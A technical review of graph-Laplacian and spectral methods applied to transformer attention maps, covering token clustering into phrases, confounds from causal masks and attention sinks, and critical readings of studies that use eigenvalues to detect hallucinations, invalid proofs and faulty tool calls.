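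A token with a high column average does not necessarily have much influence. The head multiplies each attention weight by the attended token's value vector, and earlier research found that sinks often have short value vectors. A head that gives 90% of its attention to such a token may therefore pass on very little. The features the detector relied on most tended to belong to sinks with unusually long value vectors, although Binkowski and colleagues caution that this is only a correlation. The attention map does not contain the value vectors, so no decomposition of the map alone can distinguish sinks with short value vectors from sinks with long ones.

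## Grouping words into phrases and sentences with the graph Laplacian

The graph Laplacian comes closest to the original hope of finding phrases and sentences in attention, because its eigenvectors suggest where the network of tokens is most weakly connected. A token's self-attention adds the same amount to D and to W, so it cancels in L = D − W. The Laplacian therefore depends only on attention between different tokens and leaves out the diagonal entries that determine the eigenvalues of a masked attention map.

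### The procedure

The general method is called spectral clustering. For the tokens of a text it has six steps:

1. Choose the heads and layers. The usual choice is one graph per layer, built from the average of all its heads, but a single head also works.
2. Choose the tokens. *More Room for Language* (2024), which looks for grammatical links in attention, deletes the markers for the beginning and end of a text. It then merges the pieces of each word by adding up their columns and averaging their rows. Each row of a complete map still sums to 1 after the merging.
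3. Symmetrise the map. The average of the two directions is the most common rule, but Perez and Reinauer (2022), in *The Topological BERT*, also tried the maximum, the minimum and the product. A causal mask rules out the last two, because one of the two weights is always zero and every link between different tokens would vanish.
4. Build the Laplacian L = D − W, or a normalised version of it.
5. Compute the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. For n tokens, a full decomposition takes a number of operations proportional to n³. *Geometry of Reason* puts the cost of finding only the k smallest eigenvalues at about n²k, and describes either cost as negligible for texts under 1,000 tokens.
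6. Cluster the tokens. For two groups, the signs of the Fiedler vector are enough. For more groups, one can repeat the split inside each group, or use each token's entries in several low eigenvectors as its coordinates and let an algorithm such as k-means gather nearby points.

*Interpretability-Guided Soft Pruning of Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) stops before the last step. For each head of an image model, it uses the second, third and fourth eigenvectors as the red, green and blue values of a picture, so that patches in the same group have similar colours. The paper then judges by eye what each head does. The same method would work for text, colouring words instead of patches.

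Much of the work on language models uses the eigenvalues, or the components of the token vectors along the eigenvectors, to summarise a whole text without assigning tokens to groups, for instance to detect errors. The choices in steps 1 to 4 matter for both grouping and summarising. *Training-Free Spectral Fingerprints of Voice Processing in Transformers* (2025), which compares active and passive sentences, includes checks on the normalisation, the direction of the links and the way of combining heads.

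### Why small eigenvalues mark weakly linked groups

Suppose that every token i has a number xᵢ. The Laplacian assigns a cost to the whole set of numbers:

xᵀLx = Σ Wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)²

where the sum counts each pair of tokens once. Two tokens with a strong link add a lot to the cost if their numbers differ, while two tokens with a weak link add little. If all tokens have the same number, the cost is zero, which is why the smallest eigenvalue of L is always 0. To rule out this empty solution, we require the numbers to sum to 0 and their squares to sum to 1. The lowest possible cost is then the Fiedler value, and the numbers that achieve it form the Fiedler vector. They vary little among strongly linked tokens and change mostly across weak links.

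The cost of a split into two groups follows from the same formula. Let the groups S and T contain |S| and |T| tokens, and let cut(S, T) be the total strength of the links between them. If all tokens in S share one number and all tokens in T share another, the two requirements fix both numbers up to a sign, and the cost becomes

cut(S, T) × (1/|S| + 1/|T|)

Without the part in brackets, the split that cuts the least total link weight would often separate a single weakly linked token from everything else. *BATS* (2020) uses the balanced cut to divide a document into topics, but it starts from a matrix of words and sentences instead of attention.

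Checking every possible split to find the best one is impractical for all but very short texts, since a text of 128 tokens can be split in two in about 1.7 × 10³⁸ ways. Spectral clustering solves an easier problem, in which each token can take any number instead of one of only two. The best solution to this easier problem is the Fiedler vector, which takes a fraction of a second to compute. Tokens with positive values in the vector go in one group, and those with negative values go in the other.

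The resulting split is only approximate, because using only the signs discards information. However, no split of the text can have a balanced cut below the Fiedler value, so a high value means that the graph is hard to divide anywhere. A low value means that the graph is easy to divide somewhere, though not necessarily for a grammatical reason.

A common variant, the normalised cut, divides each cut by the total link strength of a group's tokens instead of their number, and corresponds to the normalised Laplacian. *An analysis of the abstracts presented at the annual meetings* (2007), which sorts neuroscience conference abstracts by topic, uses it because it avoids separating small sets of isolated points. In this version, a token's attention to itself again affects the grouping if the totals include it.

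### An eight-token example

The text "old men sleep late young dogs run fast" has two sentences, each with two phrases of two words. In this example, the link strength between two words is 1 if they are in the same phrase, 0.3 if they are in different phrases of the same sentence, and 0.05 if they are in different sentences. Each word then has a total link strength of 1 + 2 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.05 = 1.8. These totals could not come directly from an attention map because they exceed 1, but dividing every link by 2 would only halve the eigenvalues.

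To check whether (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1) is an eigenvector, start with the entry for "old". The Laplacian multiplies the token's own number by 1.8 and subtracts the numbers of the other tokens, weighted by their links. The result is 1.8 − (1 + 0.3 + 0.3) + 4 × 0.05 = 0.4. The other entries come out as 0.4 or −0.4 in the same way, so the eigenvalue is 0.4. The complete list is:

| Eigenvalue | Eigenvectors | What they separate |
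|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | Nothing |
| 0.4 | (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1) | The two sentences |
| 1.4 (twice) | (1, 1, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, −1, −1) | The two phrases within each sentence |
| 2.8 (four times) | (1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and its counterparts in the other three phrases | The two words within each phrase |

Each level of the text has its own eigenvalue. The balanced cut gives the same answer for the sentences. The 16 links between them each have a weight of 0.05, so the penalty for separating them is 0.8 × (1/4 + 1/4) = 0.4. The penalty would be 1.07 for splitting off the phrase "old men" and 2.06 for splitting off the word "old".

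Writing p for the link strength within a phrase, q for the strength between phrases of a sentence and r for the strength between sentences, the three nonzero eigenvalues are

8r, 4q + 4r and 2p + 2q + 4r

They appear in the order sentence, phrase, word whenever r < q < p. The number of eigenvalues before a jump suggests how many groups to look for. Here the jump from 0.4 to 1.4 comes after two eigenvalues, which suggests two sentences, and the jump from 1.4 to 2.8 comes after four, which suggests four phrases.

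Real sentences are less uniform, and the eigenvalues for different levels can overlap. Suppose the links in the first sentence are weaker, 0.4 within its phrases and 0.1 between them, while those in the second stay the same. The eigenvector that separates "old" from "men" then has an eigenvalue of 1.2, below the 1.4 for the one that separates "young dogs" from "run fast". Taking the eigenvectors in order of increasing eigenvalue would split a phrase in the first sentence before separating the two phrases in the second.

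### Repeated eigenvalues

The two eigenvectors for 1.4 in the table are only one possible choice, because any combination of eigenvectors that share an eigenvalue is also an eigenvector. Their sum, (1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1), groups "old men" with "young dogs" and "sleep late" with "run fast". Their difference is equally valid and groups "old men" with "run fast", so the first grouping is not evidence of a pattern in subjects and verbs. Software may return any of these combinations. In real data, where two eigenvalues are close but not equal, a small change in the attention weights can switch the result from one combination to another.

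Using all the eigenvectors for a shared eigenvalue together solves this problem. The eigenvectors for 0.4 and 1.4, scaled to length 1, give each token three coordinates. "Old" and "men" are both at (0.35, 0.5, 0), while "sleep" and "late" are both at (0.35, −0.5, 0). Rotating the eigenvectors for 1.4 moves the points but preserves the distances between them, so a clustering algorithm that uses distances still finds the four phrases.

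However, these coordinates do not show which phrases belong to the same sentence, because each pair of the four points is exactly 1 apart. Only the Fiedler vector separates the sentences, so recovering the hierarchy requires clustering the text separately at each level.

### Clean splits without phrases

The example has phrases because we put them into the links. The harder question is whether a clean split in a real text is evidence of phrases. Suppose instead that each of eight tokens links only to its immediate neighbours, always with strength 1, so that the words have no influence at all. The eigenvalues are then

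0, 0.15, 0.59, 1.23, 2.00, 2.77, 3.41 and 3.85

and the Fiedler vector is proportional to

(0.98, 0.83, 0.56, 0.20, −0.20, −0.56, −0.83, −0.98)

Its signs split the text into the first four tokens and the last four, matching the two sentences above. The next eigenvector has the signs (+, +, −, −, −, −, +, +). Combining the signs of both vectors gives four groups: tokens 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8. These are the four "phrases", although the graph contains no information about the words.

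The same thing happens in less extreme cases. If links depend only on distance and weaken steadily as it grows, there is a Fiedler vector whose values rise or fall steadily from one end of the text to the other and change sign in the middle. A contiguous group of words is therefore very weak evidence that the method has found a phrase, even though most phrases are contiguous. This is a serious problem for attention in particular, because the summed attention that Vanni and colleagues measured closely followed how often two words occur near each other.

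In the phrase example, the Fiedler vector is flat within each sentence and drops suddenly at the boundary, while the distance-only vector slopes throughout. The eigenvalues of the distance-only graph also rise without the long plateaus seen in the phrase example. These differences are much harder to see when the weights are noisy and the phrases have unequal lengths.

A causal mask creates a different false split. If a masked head spreads its attention evenly, averaging the two directions gives tokens at positions i and j, with i before j, a link of weight 1/(2j). The Fiedler value is then 0.5 for any text length, and the Fiedler vector is (1, 1, …, 1, −(n − 1)), which separates the last token from all the others. The next eigenvectors split off the second-to-last token, then the one before it, and so on. Without the mask, evenly spread attention has a Fiedler value of 1 and no preferred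 split. The mask alone therefore halves the Fiedler value, and *Spectral Archaeology* treats a low Fiedler value as a sign of isolated clusters.

When the cut is normalised, the problem becomes a preference for splitting off the first token instead of the last. With eight tokens, the normalised cut is 0.60 for splitting off the first token, 0.71 for splitting the text in half and 0.84 for splitting off the last token.

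This confound affects an analysis of GPT-2 in the LessWrong post *Do Metastable Token Clusters exist in Trained Transformers?* The analysis rescales each attention map until all its rows and columns sum to 1, builds the graph, and labels a head as a cluster head if its average Fiedler value is below 0.3. Every GPT-2 head appeared to qualify on every prompt, but the post does not present this as a finding because the mask alone could produce it. This caution is reasonable because the only lower-triangular map whose rows and columns all sum to 1 is the identity matrix, in which each token attends only to itself, so the rescaling pushes every link between different tokens towards zero. The post describes plans to subtract the Fiedler value of a mask-only map and to repeat the analysis on BERT with an artificial mask, but it does not yet report results from either check.

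*In-Context Clustering with Large Language Models* applies a simpler correction before symmetrising, multiplying each row by the number of tokens that the row's token can attend to. When attention is spread evenly, this makes all links equal, so the false split disappears. The correction does not remove the effect of distance.

### Sinks, punctuation and averaged heads

An attention sink connects tokens that may have nothing else in common. Adding a ninth token to the example, with a link of 0.5 to each of the other eight, raises the sentence eigenvalue from 0.4 to 0.9 and the phrase eigenvalues from 1.4 to 1.9. The eigenvectors for the sentences and phrases stay the same, with a zero for the new token. A sink linked equally to every token therefore makes the text look more connected without hiding its groups. Real sinks receive more attention from some tokens than others, which can change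 the groups.

*A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* deletes the start token and rescales the rows. Deleting a sink this way can amplify noise. If 98% of a token's attention goes to the sink, rescaling multiplies the remaining 2%, including any noise in it, by 50. One alternative is to delete the sink without rescaling, so that such a token keeps only weak links.

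Punctuation can act as a sink too. If every word in a sentence attends to that sentence's full stop, the full stop helps to group those words together. In a head where all words attend to all full stops, the full stops connect the sentences to one another. Even a correct split between two sentences might only reflect the position of a full stop, which a simple program could find.

Perez and Reinauer trained a classifier on the shapes of BERT's attention graphs to detect spam, ungrammatical sentences and the sentiment of film reviews. They could reduce the number of heads from 144 to as few as ten without losing performance, but the heads they kept mostly attended to the marker that ends a text. Success with attention graphs should therefore be interpreted with caution, because a graph can evidently be useful for classifying sentences even when most of its links lead to a token without meaning.

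Averaging over heads can erase groups that are clear in each head separately. Suppose one head links token 1 to 2 and token 3 to 4, while another links 2 to 3 and 1 to 4, all with strength 1. In the average, the four tokens form a ring of links with strength 0.5, and the eigenvalues are 0, 1, 1 and 2. One eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 gives the first head's grouping and another gives the second head's, but any mixture of the two is also an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, so the eigenvalues give no reason to prefer either grouping.

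It is unclear how often this happens in practice. *In-Context Clustering with Large Language Models* found similar patterns in most heads of a layer, which would make averaging fairly harmless for its data. Choosing individual heads can also cause problems. In *Heads-up! Unsupervised Constituency Parsing via Self-Attention Heads*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2020) ranked heads by how similarly the words within a group distribute their attention. This rule gave the top rank to heads in which every word attends to the same token, or to all tokens equally. Rewarding differences between neighbouring groups instead favoured heads in which each word attends only to itself or to its neighbour. They settled on a rule that uses both measures and gives more weight to longer groups.

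Because the symmetrised links have no direction, even a correct grouping, such as "old" with "men", does not show which word modifies the other.

### Evidence from real models

No study seems to have scored the Laplacian clusters of a language model's tokens against parsed phrases, sentence boundaries or topic boundaries. The closest test of spectral clustering itself is in *In-Context Clustering with Large Language Models*, which uses lists of numbers. The study generated 10 to 50 data points in two to five clusters, wrote them out as text and gave them to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It averaged the attention over all heads in a layer and over all tokens in each data point, applied the correction for the mask and clustered the points. In its main comparison, clustering with the best layer's attention was 85% accurate, compared with 74% for asking the model directly for the clusters.

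The more detailed results are less flattering. For two clusters of points with three coordinates each, the accuracies were:

| Method | Many extreme values | Fewer extreme values | Nearly bell-shaped data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 64% | 70% | 71% |
| Spectral clustering, best layer | 77% | 85% | 88% |
| Spectral clustering, always layer 23 | 68% | 81% | 85% |
| k-means on the numbers themselves | 75% | 99% | 99% |

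With two clusters, accuracy can't fall below 50%, because the labels are interchangeable. The "best layer" is the one with the highest accuracy, so its result is optimistic, and a fixed layer does worse. When the data points were single numbers instead of triples, spectral clustering barely improved on asking the model. Attention contains information about which data points are similar, but k-means recovers the clusters much better in all but the most irregular data. These results are no reason to expect the same accuracy for phrases, because words in a phrase are grouped only partly by similarity.

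The best evidence on phrases uses attention without the Laplacian. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2020), in *Are Pre-trained Language Models Aware of Phrases?*, compared the attention rows of neighbouring words. They split each sentence where neighbouring rows differed most, then repeated this inside each part to produce a tree of nested phrases. They tested the method on *Wall Street Journal* sentences whose phrases linguists had marked by hand, and chose the best head or layer for each model on separate sentences. They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of true phrases found.

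Li and colleagues built trees from the same models but chose the heads with their ranking rule, without any marked sentences. The F1 scores for three of the models were:

| Study | BERT-base | XLNet-base | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, heads or layers chosen with marked sentences | 32.4 | 40.1 | 37.1 |
| Li and colleagues, heads chosen without them | 37.1 | 42.7 | 27.2 |

As baselines, random trees score 18.1, and an untrained XLNet scores 20.1 when its attention is used in the same way. Trees that repeatedly halve the sentence score 18.5. A Laplacian whose links depend only on distance would also repeatedly halve the sentence, so it would probably score about 18.5. All the trained models score much higher, which suggests that their attention contains more phrase structure than distance alone explains.

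But a rule that ignores the words and always splits off the first remaining word scores 39.4, because English phrases tend to branch to the right. Most of the models in the two studies score below this or barely above it. *Have Attention Heads in BERT Learned Constituency Grammar?* (2021) found that the best individual heads of BERT and its relative RoBERTa also scored only slightly above this baseline.

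The overall scores combine very different results for different types of phrase. In the study by Kim and colleagues, XLNet-base found 56% of noun phrases and 68% of adverb phrases, while the right-branching rule found 24% and 38%. But XLNet-base found only 26% of verb phrases, compared with 71% for the rule. Adding an artificial preference for right-branching trees raised XLNet-base's F1 from 40.1 to 48.3. Attention thus seems more useful for identifying short phrases than for joining them into larger ones. A spectral method would probably have the same problem, since it starts from the same attention maps.

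Other languages provide stronger evidence, because the right-branching rule fails in most of them. Li and colleagues chose heads using English sentences and applied them unchanged to eight more languages. Across all nine languages, four multilingual models had average F1 scores of 32.5 to 37.6, compared with 10.0 for the right-branching rule and 18.1 for repeated halving. The models beat every simple baseline in every language, though sometimes by only two points.

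Li and colleagues attribute GPT-2's low score without marked sentences to its lower-triangular attention maps, which made their ranking unreliable. Most current language models mask attention in the same way, so results from BERT and XLNet may not carry over to them.

There is even less evidence for boundaries in longer text. *Long-Context Modeling with Dynamic Hierarchical Sparse Attention for Memory-Constrained LLM Inference* (2025) looks for them by comparing how the tokens just before and just after a position distribute their attention, without using eigenvectors. A sharp change marks a boundary. This method uses the order of the text directly, whereas the Laplacian does not encode which token comes first.

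### What a sound test needs

A convincing test starts with text in which people have already marked the phrases, sentences or topics. F1 suits nested phrases. For topic boundaries, *Improving Context Modeling in Neural Topic Segmentation* (2020) uses the standard error score Pk. Pk is computed by sliding a window of fixed width over the text and counting how often the method wrongly places the window's two ends in the same segment or in different ones. The layer, heads and number of groups must be chosen using separate texts, or the reported accuracy will be too high.

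The most important comparison is with a graph based only on distance, in which each link has the average weight of all links between tokens that far apart. This graph keeps the tendency to attend to nearby words but removes anything specific to a particular pair. If its clusters match the marked phrases as well as the original graph's clusters do, the original clusters show nothing beyond the effect of position. The original graph should also do better than the right-branching rule, a split at every punctuation mark and an untrained copy of the model. GPT-style models also need a baseline that spreads attention evenly over the tokens the mask allows.

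Another check is to run the model again on the same words in random order, which destroys most of the grammar but keeps the vocabulary and length the same. Clusters that stay in the same positions after shuffling come from the positions, while clusters that move with their words may reflect associations between words, such as "dogs" and "run", that don't depend on the words forming a phrase.

Sentences of unequal length can make the test sharper. If an eight-token text has a sentence of two words followed by one of six, a distance-only graph splits it in the middle, while a graph with strong links inside each sentence splits it after the second word. Phrases with a gap are an even harder test. In "she picked the old phone up", "picked" and "up" belong together although three words separate them. The Laplacian can group them because its groups need not be contiguous, but a distance-only graph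 would not favor that grouping.

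## Laplacian eigenvalues as a summary of a whole text

Most studies that compute Laplacian eigenvalues for language models use them to reduce each text to a short list of numbers, rather than to group its words. They collect these lists for many texts already judged right or wrong and look for a difference between the two sets. They then check whether the attention on a new text looks more like the attention on correct answers or on wrong ones.

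This question is easier to study because the texts need only one label each, with no phrases marked. Eigenvalues also suit it well because keeping the largest few gives a list of the same length for every text.

### LapEigvals

*Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* calls its method LapEigvals. Its starting hypothesis is that hallucinations accompany bottlenecks in the flow of information between tokens, which Laplacian eigenvalues are known to reveal in other graphs. The method does not symmetrise the attention map, however, so its Laplacian differs from the one used for grouping. For each head it is

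L = D − A

where A is the masked attention map of a text with T tokens, including the prompt, and D is a diagonal matrix with the entries

Dᵢᵢ = (sum of column i of A) / (T − i + 1)

Token i can receive attention from T − i + 1 tokens, including itself, so Dᵢᵢ is the average attention it receives. Dividing by this number is meant to keep the values independent of the length of the text.

L is lower triangular, like A, so its eigenvalues are again its diagonal entries, as the paper points out:

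λᵢ = Dᵢᵢ − Aᵢᵢ

Each eigenvalue belongs to one token and equals the average attention that the token receives minus the attention it pays to itself. If m tokens come after token i and give it an average weight of rᵢ, the formula becomes

λᵢ = (rᵢ − Aᵢᵢ) × m/(m + 1)

So an eigenvalue is positive only if later tokens attend to token i, on average, more than token i attends to itself. The last token always has an eigenvalue of 0. For the earlier example "the old man slept", the calculation gives:

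| Token | Average attention received | Self-attention | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.475 | 1 | −0.525 |
| "old" | 0.333 | 0.4 | −0.067 |
| "man" | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| "slept" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Making "man" attend mainly to "the" instead of "old" left the eigenvalues of A unchanged, but it changes the Laplacian eigenvalue of "the" to −0.45 and that of "old" to −0.167. LapEigvals therefore does use attention between different words, but only through the column totals. For example, if "man" moves 0.05 of its attention from "old" to "the", while "slept" moves 0.05 from "the" to "old", four links between words change but all the eigenvalues stay the same.

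The word "spectral" is therefore formally correct but misleading, because it suggests a property of the whole network, such as how easily it splits in two, while the calculation is one subtraction per token. The Laplacian of a symmetric graph has no negative eigenvalues, and the vector (1, 1, …, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0. This matrix does not in general have either property, so the theorems that link Laplacian eigenvalues to bottlenecks don't apply to it. Even if the method detects hallucinations, that isn't evidence for the bottleneck hypothesis. Dᵢᵢ is the same column average that Binkowski and colleagues later used to find attention sinks, so λᵢ could be described more plainly as a sink score minus self-attention.

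### The preliminary test

Before training a detector, the study checked whether the eigenvalues differ between right and wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5 answered questions from six public collections of 817 to 10,000 questions each. GPT-4o-mini compared the answers with reference answers and labelled the wrong ones as hallucinations. The study discarded refusals and other answers that GPT-4o-mini could not classify.

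For each head, a Mann-Whitney test compared the log-determinant score of hallucinated and correct answers. This test checks whether the values in one group tend to rank above those in the other. The study then did the same with the ten largest Laplacian eigenvalues and counted the heads with p < 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The percentages of such heads were:

| Questions | Llama-3.1-8B: log-determinant / Laplacian | Llama-3.2-3B: log-determinant / Laplacian | Phi-3.5: log-determinant / Laplacian |
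|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 40 / 87 | 50 / 79 | 45 / 81 |
| HaluEval | 91 / 93 | 91 / 93 | 80 / 86 |
| NQ-Open | 78 / 83 | 81 / 84 | 73 / 80 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 70 / 81 | 69 / 74 | 81 / 82 |
| TriviaQA | 80 / 91 | 81 / 87 | 86 / 92 |
| TruthfulQA | 40 / 60 | 40 / 62 | 41 / 53 |

The Laplacian eigenvalues have the higher percentage in all 18 cases, but the comparison favours them. The study treated each of the ten eigenvalues from an answer as a separate example, so the test on Laplacian eigenvalues had ten times as many data points. More data points produce smaller p-values for the same underlying difference, and the ten values from one answer are not independent.

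### The trained detector

The detectors allow a fairer comparison. LapEigvals sorts the eigenvalues of each head, keeps the k largest, and joins the lists from all heads in all layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so k = 100 gives 102,400 numbers per answer. Principal component analysis reduces these to 512, and logistic regression, a classifier based on a weighted sum, uses them to estimate the probability that the answer is wrong. The classifier learns its weights from 80% of the answers and is tested on the other 20%.

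The study trained the same classifier on the log-determinant of each head and on the largest eigenvalues of A. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROCs were:

| Questions | Log-determinants | Eigenvalues of A | LapEigvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.769 | 0.782 | 0.830 |
| HaluEval | 0.827 | 0.819 | 0.874 |
| NQ-Open | 0.793 | 0.790 | 0.827 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.748 | 0.768 | 0.791 |
| TriviaQA | 0.842 | 0.843 | 0.889 |
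| TruthfulQA | 0.814 | 0.833 | 0.829 |

Across all three models, LapEigvals scored between 0.69 and 0.89 and came first in 14 of the 18 combinations, by 0.007 to 0.088. The original log-determinant method, which sums over the heads without any training, scored 0.49 to 0.59. Each result comes from a single training run. The study reports the best of five values of k and does not describe using separate data to choose k, so both eigenvalue methods' scores are probably slightly too high.

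Other checks support the ranking. On TriviaQA, LapEigvals did better with five eigenvalues per head than the eigenvalues of A did with 100. It also stayed ahead under four prompts, with AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.90. Using all layers worked better than using the best single layer, so the signal seems to be spread across layers.

### Transfer and length

A detector that recognises errors in general should also work on questions unlike those it was trained on. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* tested this with Llama-3.1-8B by training detectors on one collection of questions and testing them on another. LapEigvals had the highest AUROC in all 20 pairings that exclude TruthfulQA, but its scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.85. A detector trained on TriviaQA scored 0.82 on NQ-Open, which also consists of short factual questions. On CoQA, where the questions refer to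 a passage, it scored 0.70, compared with 0.83 for a detector trained on CoQA.

When TruthfulQA was used for either training or testing, LapEigvals scored between 0.52 and 0.63, and a baseline usually did better. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common human misconceptions, so its errors may differ in kind from those in the other collections. The paper suggests that the low scores may be due to TruthfulQA's size, since it is the smallest collection, or its unequal numbers of right and wrong answers.

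Length is a possible confound here too, and the study does not control for it. Averaging the received attention does not remove the effect of length. In a head that spreads its attention evenly, the fifth-largest eigenvalue is −0.038 for a text of 10 tokens and −0.0002 for one of 100. If wrong answers tend to be longer or shorter than right ones, a classifier could use the difference. A detector trained only on the lengths of the question and answer would show how much of the AUROC length explains.

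The map also includes the question, so the classifier could learn which kinds of questions a model usually gets wrong without detecting anything unusual about the answer. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question would test this.

### Four measures of a symmetrised graph

Two other studies symmetrise the attention maps, so their eigenvalues do depend on the whole network. *Geometry of Reason* looks for invalid mathematical proofs, and *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (Noël, 2026) looks for errors in tool calls, the instructions a model uses to operate other software. Both studies average the heads of each layer into one graph, compute its Laplacian and derive the same four measures.

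The Fiedler value is the only one of the four that depends on attention alone. The other three also use the residual stream. Let X be the table of token vectors at a layer, with one row per token, and let uₘ be the Laplacian eigenvector with eigenvalue λₘ, scaled to length 1. The energy of X along uₘ is ‖uₘᵀX‖², the squared length of the sum of the token vectors after each has been multiplied by its entry in uₘ. Dividing by the total over all N eigenvectors gives a share pₘ, and the shares sum to 1. The remaining measures are:

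| Measure | Formula | A high value means |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency energy ratio | Sum of pₘ over the half of the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues | Strongly linked tokens often have different vectors |
| Spectral entropy | −Σ pₘ log pₘ | The energy is spread over many eigenvectors |
| Smoothness | 1 − (Σ pₘλₘ) / λ_N | Strongly linked tokens have similar vectors |

Here λ_N is the largest eigenvalue. "Frequency" is an analogy with sound, in which the eigenvectors with small eigenvalues are the low notes.

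The earlier eight-token text, "old men sleep late young dogs run fast", has the eigenvalues 0, 0.4, 1.4 (twice) and 2.8 (four times), so its Fiedler value is 0.4. Suppose 60% of the energy lies along the constant eigenvector, 20% along the one that separates the sentences, 10% along the two that separate phrases and 10% along the four that separate words. The high-frequency ratio is then 0.10, and the smoothness is 1 − (0.08 + 0.14 + 0.28)/2.8 = 0.82.

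The entropy has no single value in this example because of the repeated eigenvalues. It is 1.30 if the energy at each level is spread evenly over the eigenvectors that share an eigenvalue. It can be as low as 1.09 if the software happens to return eigenvectors that line up with the token vectors.

### Valid and invalid proofs

*Geometry of Reason* gave seven models 454 proofs of competition problems, written for the proof checker Lean. The models only read the proofs. For each model, the study chose the measure, layer and threshold that best separated valid from invalid proofs. It reports the separation as Cohen's d, the difference between the two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. By convention, 0.8 counts as large, and the best measures reached 2.09 to 3.30.

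Accuracy was 86% to 96% when thresholds were tuned on all the proofs, and lower under two stricter procedures. In the first, the threshold was chosen on some of the proofs and tested once on others. In the second, nested cross-validation, a fifth of the proofs was repeatedly set aside for testing, and the measure, layer and threshold were chosen using the rest.

| Model | Measure with the largest d reported as the main result | Cohen's d | Separate test proofs | Nested cross-validation | Rule that knows only who wrote the proof |
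|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Fiedler value, layer 0 | 3.02 | 78.0% | 83.9% | 88.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | High-frequency ratio, layer 11 | 2.97 | 83.5% | 82.8% | 91.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | High-frequency ratio, layer 30 | 3.00 | 82.4% | 85.9% | 91.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Spectral entropy, layer 0 | 2.93 | 83.5% | 83.5% | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | High-frequency ratio, layer 26 | 2.43 | 80.2% | 85.0% | 92.7% |
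| Phi-3.5-mini | Smoothness, layer 25 | 3.30 | 75.8% | 84.8% | 88.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Smoothness, layer 26 | 2.09 | 73.6% | 83.9% | 92.1% |

The last column, calculated from the study's counts, shows the study's main weakness. People wrote all 154 proofs originally labelled valid, and language models wrote all 300 labelled invalid. So a rule that calls every human proof valid and every model proof invalid would have matched every original label.

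The column is below 100% because the study changed some labels. When the spectral method classified a proof as valid but Lean had rejected it, the study inspected the proof and often found that Lean had rejected it for a technical reason. It moved 33 to 51 proofs per model into the valid group and used these labels for its main results. Lean can reject sound proofs, for instance when it runs out of time, but using the method's disagreements with Lean to choose which labels to review tends to raise the method's accuracy. Two people audited 51 of the moved proofs. They classed 37% as sound with minor structural problems, 27% as rejected because of the software environment, and 14% as incomplete proofs in which the model wrote that it had failed.

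For Llama-3.2-1B, the largest effect is in the first layer (layer 0), where the Fiedler value averages 0.54 for valid proofs and 0.41 for invalid ones. The attention weights in this layer depend only on which tokens the text contains and their positions, because no token's representation yet includes information from other tokens. The difference therefore more likely reflects the proofs' vocabulary and format than the model's assessment of their logic.

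The study includes two controls for authorship. The first compares 16 model-written proofs from the corrected valid group with 16 that contain real errors. The Fiedler value of the last layer separated them with d = 1.30, but the other measures showed no significant difference. The second damages human proofs by deleting steps or inserting the wrong lemmas. With 40 damaged proofs, the high-frequency ratio in the last layer of Llama-3.2-1B rose from 0.331 to 0.378, with d = 1.10. This is better evidence that the ratio responds to content, although deleting steps also shortens the proof. Both effects are much smaller than the study's main reported effects.

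Proof search gives more direct evidence because every candidate comes from the same model, so differences between authors cannot explain the results. Llama-3.1-8B wrote 16 proofs for each problem, and a ranking method chose one. Ranking by the high-frequency ratio chose a correct proof for 34.2% of problems, compared with 29.8% for ranking by the probability the model assigned to the text and 22.4% for a random choice. Combining the ratio with that probability gave 37.1%, so the ratio seems to add useful information.

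Length alone does not explain the results either, because accuracy stayed between 91% and 98% in five groups of proofs sorted by length. The effect was smaller for more complicated proofs, with a Cohen's d of 6.69 for proofs with a single step and 1.31 for those with seven or more. For 227 ordinary-language solutions to mathematics problems, Cohen's d was 0.78 and accuracy was 77.1%, barely above the 76.6% from always giving the more common verdict.

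Some of the reported numbers are also hard to reconcile with the definitions. Smoothness must lie between 0 and 1, but the average for invalid proofs is 1.012 in one layer of Llama-3.2-3B and −0.144 in one layer of Phi-3.5-mini. Weighting heads by total attention gives d = 3.00 and a plain average gives 2.91, although the two methods are identical when every row sums to 1. The code must therefore differ from the published formulas, and the largest effect in the study, for Phi-3.5-mini, relies on smoothness.

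### Errors in tool calls

The second study is also by Noël, who wrote *Geometry of Reason*. It avoids the authorship problem because each model produces both the right and the wrong tool calls. Three models each made 1,000 calls for tasks from a public tool-use collection. Qwen2.5-0.5B made 200 errors, Mistral-7B 207 and Llama-3.1-8B 217. The errors include invented function names and wrong parameter values.

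The most prominent result is that smoothness in layer 26 of Llama-3.1-8B detected 213 of the 217 errors, a recall of 98.2%. Its precision, the share of flagged calls that were wrong, was 23.6%, so it must have flagged about 900 of the 1,000 calls. Flagging all of them would have given a recall of 100% and a precision of 21.7%. Its AUROC was 0.541, close to guessing, so the result does not support Noël's description of single-layer measures as near-perfect detectors. Spectral entropy in layer 3 of Mistral-7B has the same problem, with a recall of 94.7% and a precision of 22.0%.

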